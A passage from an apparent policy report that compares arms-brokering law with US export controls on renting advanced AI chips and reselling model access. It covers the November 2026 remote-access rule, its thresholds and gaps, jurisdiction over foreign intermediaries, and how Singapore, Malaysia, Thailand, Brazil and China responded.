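| Identity | Legal and trading names, owners, ultimate parent and its headquarters | The same, plus the website and the addresses of the servers that customers connect to |
| Supply | Data centres, owners of the chips, number and type of chips, total TPP | Developers, the accounts it uses with each, and written permission to resell |
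| Customers | Each customer above a set capacity, its ultimate parent, and whether it resells | The same for the largest customers, and totals by country for the rest |
| Annual volume | Chip-hours by type of chip | Tokens by model, taken from the developer's invoices |
| Agents | Names and commissions | Names and commissions |

An agent that only makes introductions would file a shorter version, naming the sellers who pay its commissions and the customers it has brought them. A marketplace would count as the seller for every owner on its platform. Either could certify, as an arms broker can, that it had done no business that year.

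The register should list only customers above a threshold, because listing everyone who uses a large aggregator like SiliconFlow would invade their privacy and overwhelm the regulator. A firm that supplies large blocks of chips to a few dozen customers could list them all in an afternoon. The official estimate for completing an arms broker's report is two hours. An AI seller would need longer the first time, but its billing system already holds most of the required information.

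For model access, the written permission is the most informative item, because it distinguishes an aggregator from a relay and customers cannot see it. A regulator could publish its list of permitted resellers, as Estonia did with its brokers, so that customers, payment companies and server hosts could check a seller without asking Anthropic or OpenAI. The server addresses would help to measure the trade, because anyone who scanned for relays, as Team Cymru did, could exclude the authorised sellers from the results.

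The developer's invoices are a better basis for reporting a seller's annual volume than the seller's own logs, which may be false. The developer keeps copies of the invoices, so a regulator can check what the seller files. If an aggregator reported buying one billion tokens and the developer had sold it three billion, the regulator would have reason to ask why. A seller that pools stolen accounts would have no genuine invoices to file for that usage.

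For computing power, the useful item to report is the customer's ultimate parent. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS will receive licence applications for chips going to large data centres, but these will not give a general picture of who rents from whom. If Megaspeed had filed a form naming its customers and their parents for 2024, it would have given officials the names of Apex and its parent, Alibaba. Officials would also have seen Megaspeed's transfer to Swiftdata in late 2023. Instead, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records. The form would have helped only if Megaspeed, a Singapore company, had been required to file with a foreign regulator and had done so truthfully.

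A register modelled on the American arms rules would need two changes. It would have to cover anyone who rents out capacity above the threshold, including firms that own hardware. Otherwise it would have missed the two best-documented suppliers, since Megaspeed bought servers and Nscale financed its own chips. It would also have to drop the exclusion for affiliates, at least where the parent is a restricted user under export law, or firms like Spring would not have to register.

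A register still wouldn't identify the engineer who logs in. Each firm can report only its own suppliers and customers. But if every reseller must name its customers who resell, an official can trace the subleases from the data centre through each reseller in turn. If the entries stop, the last one names the firm that should have filed next.

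## Licensing individual deals and large volumes

Officials can use a register to see who is in a trade, but they need a separate power to stop a particular sale. American law gives them that power over brokered weapons and, since November 2026, over chips that serve Chinese customers remotely. An arms broker needs permission because of what the deal contains, even if that is a single rifle. The chip licence is required only above a set volume of computing power, and the duty to apply falls mainly on whoever owns or runs the machines.

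### Which arms deals need approval

Section 129.4 of the ITAR, reproduced in eCFR's *Requirement for approval*, requires brokers to get DDTC's approval before arranging certain deals. The rule covers every foreign weapon and military service on the US Munitions List, but only selected types of American goods, including firearms, ammunition, rockets, grenades, warships, tanks, military aircraft, drones, night-vision equipment and chemical agents. It sets no minimum quantity or value.

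A broker who arranges a sale of Bulgarian body armour generally needs approval, while one who arranges the same sale of American body armour does not, because officials can already refuse a licence to the exporter of American arms. A Bulgarian weapon going to Africa through a broker in Virginia has no American exporter, so the broker's request may be the only time an American official looks at the deal.

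The timing is strict as well. Because soliciting counts as brokering, on a plain reading the broker needs approval before looking for a buyer.

### Exemptions and open licences

Section 129.5 exempts some of these deals from approval. A broker under contract to a US government agency generally needs no separate approval, because the agency is supposed to control the deal itself. Deals in foreign weapons are also exempt if the parties arrange them entirely within NATO or a few other allied countries, such as Australia, Japan and South Korea, and the weapons are to stay there.

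Both exemptions let a deal proceed without prior DDTC review and rely on a check by someone else. For allied countries, the exemption depends on the stated destination. A broker could forge a purchase order as convincing as Shimon Yelinek's Panamanian one, but in the name of a NATO country's police force, and DDTC would not question the deal beforehand.

The exemption for government contracts has a different weakness. DDTC might well have approved the contracts whose weapons later reached Islamic State, because most of the leaks happened after delivery. Those deals are better evidence that governments misjudge their own customers than that brokers abuse the exemption.

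Britain and some other European countries also issue open licences, each allowing any number of deals in specified goods to specified destinations. These licences spare officials from reading hundreds of routine applications, but officials then learn of a bad deal only from the broker's records, after the weapons have been shipped. Nobody knows how much diversion has occurred through exempt deals and open licences.

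The November 2026 rule is similar. It requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries with a high risk of diversion, but exempts companies with US headquarters if they submit monthly reports, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

### How the chip licence works

The rental part of the rule, with its threshold of 12 million TPP for Chinese customers, is a new section of the export regulations, 744.24. A supplier needs a licence when it knows that its chips will go into a data centre above that threshold. BIS applies the rule to data centres "wherever located", so CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) is wrong to describe it as a control on data centres in countries under an American arms embargo. The embargo list determines which countries' customers count, so the rule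 covers data centres in Norway as well as Malaysia.

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the rule as requiring a licence for every covered chip that will go into such a data centre, not only those the Chinese customer will use. If Nscale still had Spring as a tenant in Glomfjord, it would need a licence for its next shipment of chips there, even if they were for a Norwegian hospital. This is probably why the firm suggests that operators consider serving their Chinese customers from separate sites.

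Using separate sites helps only if they operate separately, because the count includes "linked data centres", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two halls would count as one site if a fast connection between them were used to run one customer's jobs across both.

A change in how chips are used can require a licence even if the chips stay in place. For example, if a data centre bought its chips for European customers in 2025 and signs a large Chinese tenant in 2027, BIS treats this as a transfer that needs a licence. Export rules normally disregard American parts that make up a small share of a foreign product's value, usually up to 25 per cent, but this control applies however small the American share is.

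BIS reviews applications case by case, with no presumption for or against the applicant. The January 2026 policy on selling certain chips to China shows what conditions BIS can attach. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers receive, the Chinese buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users, and an outside laboratory must test every shipment (Federal Register, 2026). A licence for a data centre in Norway could carry similar conditions, such as a cap on the Chinese customers' share of the site.

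### Existing suppliers and recommender systems

Existing suppliers have 90 days, ending on 17 February 2027, to get a licence, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have until 21 December 2026 to arrive.

An operator that misses the February deadline will "face future export restrictions". This threat is much more serious for a company that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips than for one that has filled its data halls and whose Chinese tenant has paid years in advance. The latter might decide to run its existing machines until they wear out.

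The rule excludes commercial recommender systems because, according to BIS, they "do not pose the same national security threat" as advanced AI models. That is a sensible judgement about risk, but a supplier will find it hard to verify that a customer is running only a recommender system. The same chips can also train a language model, and the supplier normally cannot see which workload is running.

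The threshold's effect also depends heavily on whether exempt chips count towards the 12 million TPP. If they don't, Spring could have said that 2,000 of its 2,304 chips in Norway served TikTok's recommendations, and the other 304 would have come to 10.9 million TPP, below the threshold. ByteDance would not need to lie, because TikTok does need many chips for recommendations.

### How many chips make 12 million

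TPP is roughly a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 (1,979 × 8). Newer chips have higher ratings, so it takes fewer of them to reach the threshold. Operators usually install these chips in servers of eight or racks of 72, so the largest installation that stays below the threshold is smaller than dividing the threshold by one chip's TPP would suggest.

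| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips that make 12 million | Largest installation below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | about 760 | 94 servers (752 chips) |
| B200 | about 36,000 | about 333 | 41 servers (328 chips) |
| Blackwell chip in a 72-chip rack | about 40,000 | 300 | 4 racks (288 chips) |

Alibaba's subsidiary Apex far exceeded this threshold. If the systems in its two largest deals with Megaspeed were 72-chip racks, those deals came to about 250 times the threshold.

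The threshold measures speed but not how long a customer keeps the chips. A company that rents 2,000 H100s for a week counts as large, while one that rents 750 for a year does not, although the second does almost 20 times as much computing. The H200 also has the same TPP as the H100, although its much larger memory is an advantage for running large models.

A laboratory could do useful work with a cluster below the threshold. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have about the same TPP as H100s. A cluster of 750 H100s would supply those hours in about five months. V3 is far behind the best models of 2026, and the figure excludes experiments before the final run. Still, BIS says the rule targets computing power that can train or run advanced models, and a cluster just under the threshold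 can do both, though slowly.

### One count for each customer or for the whole site

Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 160 B200s in the same data hall. Each company's chips total 5.8 million TPP, less than half the threshold, but all three companies' chips total 17.3 million. The operator would need a licence if the rule adds the three rentals together, but not if it counts them separately.

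This is not settled as of December 2026. In its explanation of the rule, BIS refers to computing power supplied to "an entity" with Chinese headquarters, but elsewhere to volumes supplied to "companies". The two law firms also differ, with Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* using the singular and Morrison Foerster the plural. The word "aggregate" before TPP does not settle it, because it may only mean adding up the chips.

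Adding the customers together seems the better reading. Morrison Foerster apply the threshold to a data centre or a group of linked ones, and they suggest moving Chinese customers to separate sites, which treats those customers as one group. But they also call the mechanics of aggregation a key issue on which companies should consider commenting, which suggests the answer is unclear. Until BIS clarifies, a careful operator should identify all its covered customers, even the small ones, and count them together. An operator with one Chinese tenant on 328 B200s would go over the threshold by renting a single eight-chip server to another.

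### One customer and three suppliers

Neither reading addresses a customer that rents from several companies. Suppose a Chinese laboratory rents 328 B200s from each of three companies, in Norway, Japan and Australia, whose data centres are unconnected. It would have access to 984 chips and 35.4 million TPP, almost three times the threshold.

| Arrangement | TPP at each site | TPP for the largest single customer | Licence if each customer counts separately | Licence if customers count together |
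|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring's 2,304 chips in Norway | 82.9 million | 82.9 million | Yes | Yes |
| Three Chinese companies with 160 chips each in one hall | 17.3 million | 5.8 million | No | Yes |
| One laboratory with 328 chips from each of three unlinked suppliers | 11.8 million | 35.4 million | No | No |

No supplier in the last row breaks the rule, assuming it has no other Chinese customers. Even if the Norwegian company found out about the other two leases, its own site would still be at 11.8 million. The laboratory could make the sites "linked" by training a single model across all three, but the suppliers might not know. It probably would not do this, since training over such distances is slow and awkward. It could instead train on one cluster, test smaller models on the second and generate training data on the third.

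The wording seems to allow the same thing with a single supplier, because the threshold applies to each site and Morrison Foerster's account contains no rule that counts one operator's sites together. An operator with three genuinely separate data centres could apparently serve the laboratory from all of them.

Reports like those arms brokers file would expose the arrangement if they all went to one office. An official would find three entries of 11.8 million TPP with the same ultimate parent. However, the reporting threshold would have to be far below the licensing threshold, or none of the three suppliers would file. A threshold ten times lower, as Tang and Tran's working group suggested for catching split jobs, would be 1.2 million TPP, or about 33 B200s. A small cloud company could easily rent that many chips to one client, so the number of reports would grow considerably.

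The reports would also leave the official with nothing to enforce, since no one had needed a licence. BIS would have to change the threshold so that it applied to a customer's total across all suppliers. It has written limits of that type before. According to PolicyRisk's *Government Now Controls Who Gets the Smart Robot Brains*, one exception in the AI Diffusion Rule, which was not available for shipments through distributors, had a limit that applied "even across multiple exporters". A supplier cannot comply with a customer-wide limit alone, because it doesn't know what its customer has rented elsewhere. Either customers would have to declare their other leases, or BIS would have to tell suppliers when a customer was near the limit.

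### When the reseller owns no chips

An arms broker needs approval even if the broker never handles the weapons. The chip licence, by contrast, covers exporting, re-exporting or transferring a physical object, and a compute reseller does none of these in the ordinary sense.

BIS partly anticipated this. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after it has received its chips, BIS requires the owner, the operator "or other party making the transfer" to get a licence. The rule also covers indirect access, so an operator that knows a reseller is passing capacity to ByteDance needs the licence even though its direct customer is the reseller.

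The rules are hard to apply when an operator doesn't know who is using its chips. For example, a Singapore reseller might rent 2,000 B200s in Malaysia and sublet them to a Chinese laboratory without telling the owner. The owner lacks the knowledge that would oblige it to apply for a license, and the reseller, which has that knowledge, doesn't hold the chips. BIS could argue that the reseller is the "other party making the transfer", because export rules define a transfer within a country as a change in who uses an item or for what, and the sublease caused that change. The reseller would answer that it cannot transfer machines it never held. BIS's argument is reasonable, but no court has tested it. Export rules also forbid anyone to cause or aid a violation, which would help BIS most against a reseller that had lied to the owner about its customers.

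The rule is less likely to cover a marketplace. If a marketplace finds 1,000 B200s for a laboratory, 20 from each of 50 owners, no site comes near the threshold. The sites might count as linked if the platform's software spreads one customer's work across them, since the definition includes sharing resources and balancing workloads. But it also includes replicating data as a unified whole, which a simple matching service has no reason to do. The agent who introduced Spring to a landlord would need no licence.

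### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute behind BIS's rules. The Commerce Department could then regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export, re-export and transfer abroad. This would allow BIS to require a licence from companies that sell remote access, including the Singapore reseller in the example above, whether or not they own the chips.

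The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. In November, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that the bill or something similar would probably move forward. As of 4 December, SemiAnalysis, the research firm where they work, still listed the bill as upcoming legislation.

The bill also matters for data centres in the United States. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the same firm, points out that Chinese companies may lawfully build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Section 744.24 controls exports, re-exports and transfers in foreign countries, so it does not cover a chip that stays in Virginia. A Chinese laboratory's landlord may currently need a licence for 400 B200s in Norway but not for 4,000 in Virginia. American officials have more power over an American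 landlord, which is a reason to treat the two cases differently, but the November rule does not require that landlord to report anything.

Even if the bill passes, BIS will have to write a rule before any reseller needs a licence. The bill would also do little about relay services, because it covers only access to items on the Commerce Department's control list, which no longer includes model weights.

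### The government's reasons and the industry's objections

BIS presents section 744.24 as a logical extension of the licences it already required for shipping chips to companies with a Chinese parent. It also says that computing power on this scale can support weapons development, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. The comparison with exports is a stronger argument than these dangers because it doesn't depend on predicting what any particular customer will do. But a few rented chips are much less worrying than a few exported ones, which BIS recognised by setting a threshold.

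In April 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip makers, complained to BIS that the earlier AI Diffusion Rule imposed worldwide controls on mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size" (SIA, 2025). The letter does not concern the November rule, whose rental control partly addresses both points by setting a minimum size and leaving out one large commercial use. The association also complained that BIS had worked from inaccurate data. That complaint is harder to dismiss, because BIS never quantified the rental trade and outsiders cannot judge whether 12 million is the right number.

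The objections to the new rule are mostly about money. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since BIS issued it, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips, and that banks have suspended loans. The halted shipments probably have more to do with the new country licences than with the rental threshold, so the total is a poor measure of what the threshold alone costs. It also includes delayed deals, and an operator that gets its licence in February may carry on as before.

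Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, reports that before BIS acted, Nvidia had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, which drew the complaint that "it will definitely hurt business". Nscale, which depended on Spring for most of its 2025 revenue, would have failed this test if Nvidia counted Spring as Chinese. A revenue test catches different firms from a TPP threshold. A small company that rents all of its 100 chips to a Chinese client would fail Nvidia's test but stay well below the BIS threshold. A very large company could earn 40 per cent of its revenue from Chinese laboratories and pass Nvidia's test, but need a licence for every site that served them.

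AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to respond by training models at home and running them abroad. The threshold of 12 million makes this easier, because a company could rent a few hundred chips in each of a dozen countries and stay under the limit in all of them.

The way the government made the rule is also open to objection. BIS issued it without prior notice or comment, CyberScoop reports, and the agency's own press release says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Whether the drafters of the threshold consulted the engineers and licensing officers who will have to apply it matters more than who wrote the rule. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS can amend the rule afterwards. Existing suppliers must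 have their licences four weeks after comments close, so many will have to apply before they know how BIS counts their customers.

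## Reaching intermediaries in other countries

The November 2026 rule applies to a British company's data centre in Norway that rents chips to a Singaporean firm with a Chinese parent. None of these companies is American or acts in the United States. American authority over the arrangement comes from the origin of the chips.

Governments claim authority over intermediaries on four main grounds. Territory covers what anyone, including foreigners, does inside the country. Nationality covers a state's own citizens and companies wherever they work. Ownership or control covers foreign companies that its nationals own or run. Origin covers goods that came from the state, no matter who holds them now. Other governments seldom object to claims based on territory or nationality, but they object much more often to claims based on ownership or origin, because these can bind people who have never been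 to the country making the claim.

### What arms brokering laws claim

American arms-brokering law covers brokers based on their location, nationality or ownership. It applies to an American who arranges arms deals from Dubai, a Ukrainian who does so from Miami, and a Cypriot company that Americans own or control. Americans own a company if they hold more than half of its voting shares. The regulation presumes that they control it if they hold at least 25 per cent, unless a single foreigner holds an equal or larger share.

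Until 2013, the US regulation also covered foreigners "otherwise subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", without explaining who they were. The 2011 proposal would have covered any foreigner abroad who acted on an American's behalf, such as a Greek consultant whom an American helicopter maker hired to win an order from the Greek army. The State Department dropped this from the final rule and required foreigners to register only if they are in the United States or Americans own or control them. As a result, the brokers it expected to leave the register were all foreign. These brokers and those who could merge their entries with another registration had been paying about $3.6 million a year in fees, or $2,250 each.

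But the department pointed out in the same notice that nobody may export or retransfer American weapons without its written authorisation, whoever arranged the deal. The helicopters still need a licence, although the Greek consultant no longer has to register. The gap concerns foreign weapons, since a Greek in Athens who brokers Bulgarian rifles to an African buyer is outside American brokering law unless an American owns or controls his company.

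Britain regulates its nationals' arms deals abroad according to what they sell. When these controls began in 2004, a Briton overseas needed a licence only for torture equipment, long-range missiles and deals with embargoed countries. The government later added small arms, light weapons, shoulder-launched missiles and cluster munitions. A Briton living in Cyprus now needs a licence to broker rifles but not tanks, unless the tanks are for an embargoed country. This focuses regulation on the trades where brokers have done most harm, and it spares the many Britons who work for foreign defence companies from needing a licence for every sale.

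The European Union's 2003 common position on arms brokering requires member states to control brokering on their own territory. It only encourages them to consider controlling brokering abroad by nationals who live or have a business at home. Neither provision covers a French broker who emigrates to Dubai and works from there, so France has to decide for itself whether to pursue him.

### The Minin case

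Italian police arrested Leonid Minin, an Israeli businessman born in Ukraine, at a hotel outside Milan in August 2000 and found cocaine, diamonds and about 1,500 pages of business papers. United Nations investigators used the papers to reconstruct a flight that had carried 113 tonnes of ammunition from Ukraine to Côte d'Ivoire that July. The ammunition was officially for the Ivorian army, but part of it went on to Liberia, which was under a UN arms embargo. The arms case against Minin later collapsed while he was in an Italian prison.

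An Italian court convicted Minin of the drug offence, and prosecutors charged him with arms trafficking. In 2002 the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, found that Italy had no jurisdiction over the arms charges because the weapons had never passed through the country. Minin was free by the end of the year. This account of the ruling comes from the arms-control literature, not the judgment itself, whose reasoning may be narrower.

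Several states had some connection to Minin. The ammunition came from Ukraine, but Ukraine had approved its export to a government that was entitled to buy it. Israel could have relied on his citizenship if its law had covered brokering abroad. Italy had Minin and his papers, but arranging an arms deal was not an offence there. Its arms law dealt with weapons entering and leaving Italy, so his presence in Milan was irrelevant. If arranging the sale had been a crime, his calls and faxes from the hotel might have been enough for a trial.

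A year later, a Panamanian court dismissed the charges against Shimon Yelinek for the same reason, since the rifles had gone from Nicaragua to Colombia. Both cases suggest that a law on AI resellers should make the resale or introduction itself an offence, wherever the chips or servers are. The chip licence does not do this because BIS based it on transfers of hardware.

### Moving to a country without controls

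An arms broker who needs only a telephone and a bank account can choose which country to be regulated in. In mid-2006 UNIDIR estimated that only about 40 of the UN's 192 member states had laws on brokering, two-thirds of them in Europe. International agreements did little to close this gap. The UN's 2001 protocol on firearms only asks states to consider regulating brokers, and the registration it suggests is for brokers operating within a state's territory.

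The Small Arms Survey found that arms brokers often lived outside both the country the weapons came from and the country they went to. A broker might put his company in a tax haven and split the payment among several offshore bank accounts, usually held by shell companies. He could also register the aircraft in a country with lax checks. When scandals forced Liberia's aviation register and Tonga's shipping register to close or reform, other countries offered registration instead, and UN investigators noted that a company could re-register within hours.

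Countries that have been havens for brokers sometimes tighten their laws. Geza Mezosy moved to South Africa after losing his Belgian licence and was arrested there in 1998. In 2002, South Africa adopted one of the broadest definitions of brokering. It covers people who pass on documents or payments for a deal, and it counts rewards other than money.

Compute resellers are much less mobile than arms brokers. A data centre needs a building, a power supply and months of work, so an operator who dislikes Malaysia's rules cannot quickly rebuild in Brazil. The company that signs the leases can move easily, but its machines stay where officials can find them. Relays are as mobile as the brokers' aircraft companies, since an operator needs only a rented server and a new batch of accounts to start again elsewhere.

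### How American law follows a chip

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of the advanced ones in Taiwan. A B200 can travel from Taiwan to Malaysia without entering the United States. BIS can still require a licence, largely because the foreign direct product rule extends American export law to some foreign-made goods produced with American technology.

The rule applies when a product meets two tests, one for how it was made and one for where it is going. To meet the first, the product must come directly from specified American technology or software, or from a factory that depends on equipment made with them. Nearly every advanced AI chip meets this test, because chip designers almost everywhere use American design software and the leading factories use American machines. The second test covers only listed countries or particular buyers, so a chip made in Taiwan for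 a Norwegian hospital can meet the first test and still need no licence.

A simple version of the rule dates from 1959, but it became a major instrument only in 2020, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used it to cut off the Chinese company Huawei from TSMC's factories. BIS wrote a version for advanced AI chips in October 2022, and its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added versions for chip-making equipment and for certain blacklisted companies. In May 2025 BIS also warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could break American rules, because Huawei had probably relied on American technology to produce them. If BIS is right, a data centre in Malaysia could not avoid American rules by buying Ascend chips.

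Allies have resisted claims of this kind. In June 1982 the Reagan administration forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and foreign companies using American licences, to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and Washington lifted the ban that November. Resistance is harder for a chip maker today. TSMC obeys because it needs American machines, and Nscale would obey because it wants Nvidia's next generation of chips. Such claims are most effective against companies that must keep buying from American suppliers.

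### Where the ultimate parent has its headquarters

For advanced chips, the buyer's address often matters less than the headquarters of its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership. Spring's ultimate parent is ByteDance, in Beijing, so selling it advanced chips anywhere outside the United States requires a licence.

BIS goes by where a company is headquartered because where it is incorporated would be a poor guide. ByteDance and Alibaba both have top holding companies in the Cayman Islands, which are not under an American arms embargo, so a test based on incorporation would have treated both groups as Cayman companies.

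The parent test determines whether a seller needs a licence to supply chips to a foreign buyer with a Chinese parent. It does not give the United States authority over ByteDance, whereas American brokering law makes an American owner's foreign subsidiary directly answerable. Under the chip rules, American authority still comes from the chip, so BIS would normally pursue the seller first. ByteDance's main risk is losing future supplies.

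The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (31 May 2026) shows how the test came into doubt. BIS introduced the test in November 2023 as a separate provision. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licence, and four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule. Exporters could reasonably ask whether the older requirement still applied. BIS answered that it did, and that its promise not to enforce the rule never covered buyers with Chinese parents.

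Both sides in the dispute over whether there was a loophole were partly right. The requirement existed throughout, but for a year it was part of a rule that BIS had publicly abandoned. According to Tolomia's anonymous source, Chinese subsidiaries were buying chips in bulk at roughly that time. The guidance lets data centres keep such machines running only "until further notice".

The guidance gives no percentage at which a shareholder becomes a parent. Anthropic's terms are clearer because they set the threshold at half. It is unclear how the BIS test applies to a joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a Malaysian company. A Singapore firm whose only shareholder is a Chinese citizen living in Singapore probably passes, since the test depends on where companies are headquartered, not on their owners' citizenship. A Chinese company that genuinely moves its head office to Singapore might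 also pass.

According to BIS, the November rule requires exporters and data centres to check for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. An operator whose checks find a 30 per cent Chinese shareholder may still not know whether it needs a licence.

### Licences for five countries

The November rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which it treats as countries with a high risk of diversion. This applies even if neither the buyer nor its customers have any connection to China. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

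Here the parent test works the other way round. A buyer that is headquartered in the United States or has an American ultimate parent is exempt if it meets the reporting requirements. A Malaysian hospital group needs a licence to buy a few servers, while Microsoft does not need one for its data centre in Malaysia. BIS can supervise American companies more easily, which justifies some difference in treatment, but the exemption also gives them a commercial advantage. The Nation's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) warned Thai readers of higher data-centre costs and an advantage for American cloud firms.

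BIS also warned governments that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule. These countries could face import restrictions, further chip licence requirements and a lower standing in the American export-control system. Foreign companies and individuals involved in evasion could be blacklisted or temporarily banned from receiving exports. The trade penalties go beyond any of the four grounds of jurisdiction. The United States has no authority over a landlord in Johor who rents space to a tenant evading the rule, but Malaysia does, and the threat gives Malaysia a reason to use that authority.

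BIS does not define what counts as tolerating evasion. A government might refuse to let American inspectors in, or have no law against what a reseller is doing, as was the case in Malaysia in June 2025.

### How the five countries responded

Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, said on 17 November that the country does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use it to get around them. *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that he also offered to help American officials check how companies there use chips, as Singapore did when BIS inspected Megaspeed in June 2025. American inspectors need such consent because a claim based on the chips' origin does not entitle them to enter a building in another country.

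In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 per cent of the chips were in use there. Wong explained that most chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to other countries. He said the rule's effect on this trade was manageable, and he was more concerned about chips for data centres in Singapore itself. Because Singapore has little hardware to inspect but many companies placing orders, its government is better placed to check paperwork and ownership than machines.

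Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reports that two ministries were consulting affected companies. Stan's *Singapore presses US on new AI chip export rules* (2026) reports that the Megaspeed investigation was continuing. Singapore and the United States have agreed to work out practical arrangements for "trusted access".

Malaysia had more to lose, since its investment in data centres and cloud computing was 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, quickly said that operators should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also asked Washington to clarify the rule, including how it treats data-centre services for third parties, which is the business that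 compute resellers are in, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington had formally communicated its requirements.

*Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that Johari told parliament on 1 December that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia chips. He asked how Washington expected enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". His complaint is a good argument for the kind of register that arms brokers have to join. A government that has never required importers or resellers to identify themselves cannot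 act on a threat about evasion, even if it wants to. The article is less reliable on the legal force of Malaysia's instructions. It says in one place that the government "asked" operators to avoid Megaspeed's companies and in another that it "ordered" them to, while CNA had earlier reported only advice. The difference matters because an operator can ignore advice without breaking Malaysian law.

On the same day, the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said he would accept a condition that American companies making chips in Malaysia export them only to the United States, but he refused similar conditions for Chinese or other foreign investors (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). The November rule licenses chips going into Malaysia, whereas he was talking about chips made there, apparently with other trade negotiations in mind. He did not say whether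 Malaysia would stop a local data centre from renting American chips to a Chinese company, which is what the United States most wants stopped.

Thailand's central bank expected the US curbs on AI chips to have a limited impact, provided certain conditions were met, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026). Brazil's government began to assess the effects. Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026; roughly, "Lula government assesses impact of US restriction on chip imports") stresses that the restriction covers American companies' chips even when they are made outside the US. Queiroz's *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (2026; roughly, "US restricts chip sales to Brazil on suspicion of diversion") lists a federal supercomputer among the purchases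 at risk, but notes that the measure is a licence requirement, not an embargo.

BIS did not explain why Brazil is on the list. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) gives a TikTok data centre under construction at the port of Pecém, in the country's north-east, as the most likely reason. If so, the five-country licence would cover a gap in the rental control, which excludes recommender systems like TikTok's. In its summary of the rule, BIS attached no such exclusion to the five-country licence.

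More American measures may follow. Wen (2026, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*) reports that members of Congress want the annual defence bill to include several export controls.

### China's response

China had objected to the May guidance within days, when a commerce ministry spokesperson accused the United States of abusing export controls and harming Chinese companies (Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026)). It reacted more strongly in November. The foreign ministry called the new rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", Beijing's usual term for American law applied abroad (Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026)). The commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted (Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access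 to advanced semiconductors* (2026)).

The complaint has some merit, because the rule governs dealings between companies that may all be outside the United States. But China, like the United States, has claimed authority over goods abroad because of their origin in its own territory. In October 2025 its commerce ministry announced licence requirements for foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. It suspended the measure a month later.

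### A relay in Beijing

A relay could be run by Chinese citizens from an office in Haidian, with customers in China who pay in yuan. It would buy Claude accounts from merchants and resell access without Anthropic's permission. Apart from the accounts, it would have no business abroad.

The United States cannot base jurisdiction over the relay on nationality, or on ownership, since no American has a share in the business. Origin looks more promising because Claude is an American product, but the foreign direct product rule applies to items such as chips, equipment, software and technology, and the relay's customers receive only text from Anthropic. BIS has withdrawn the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended the foreign direct product rule to certain models trained abroad with American chips.

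Territory is the best remaining basis for American jurisdiction. Every request ends at a computer that Anthropic controls, often in the United States, and the relays that Team Cymru found on American servers operate at least partly in the United States. Prosecutors could also argue that operators who use stolen cards or accounts harm American victims. Even a sound legal claim would not bring the operators before an American court while they stay in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Anthropic could sue them for breach of contract, but it would struggle to collect damages.

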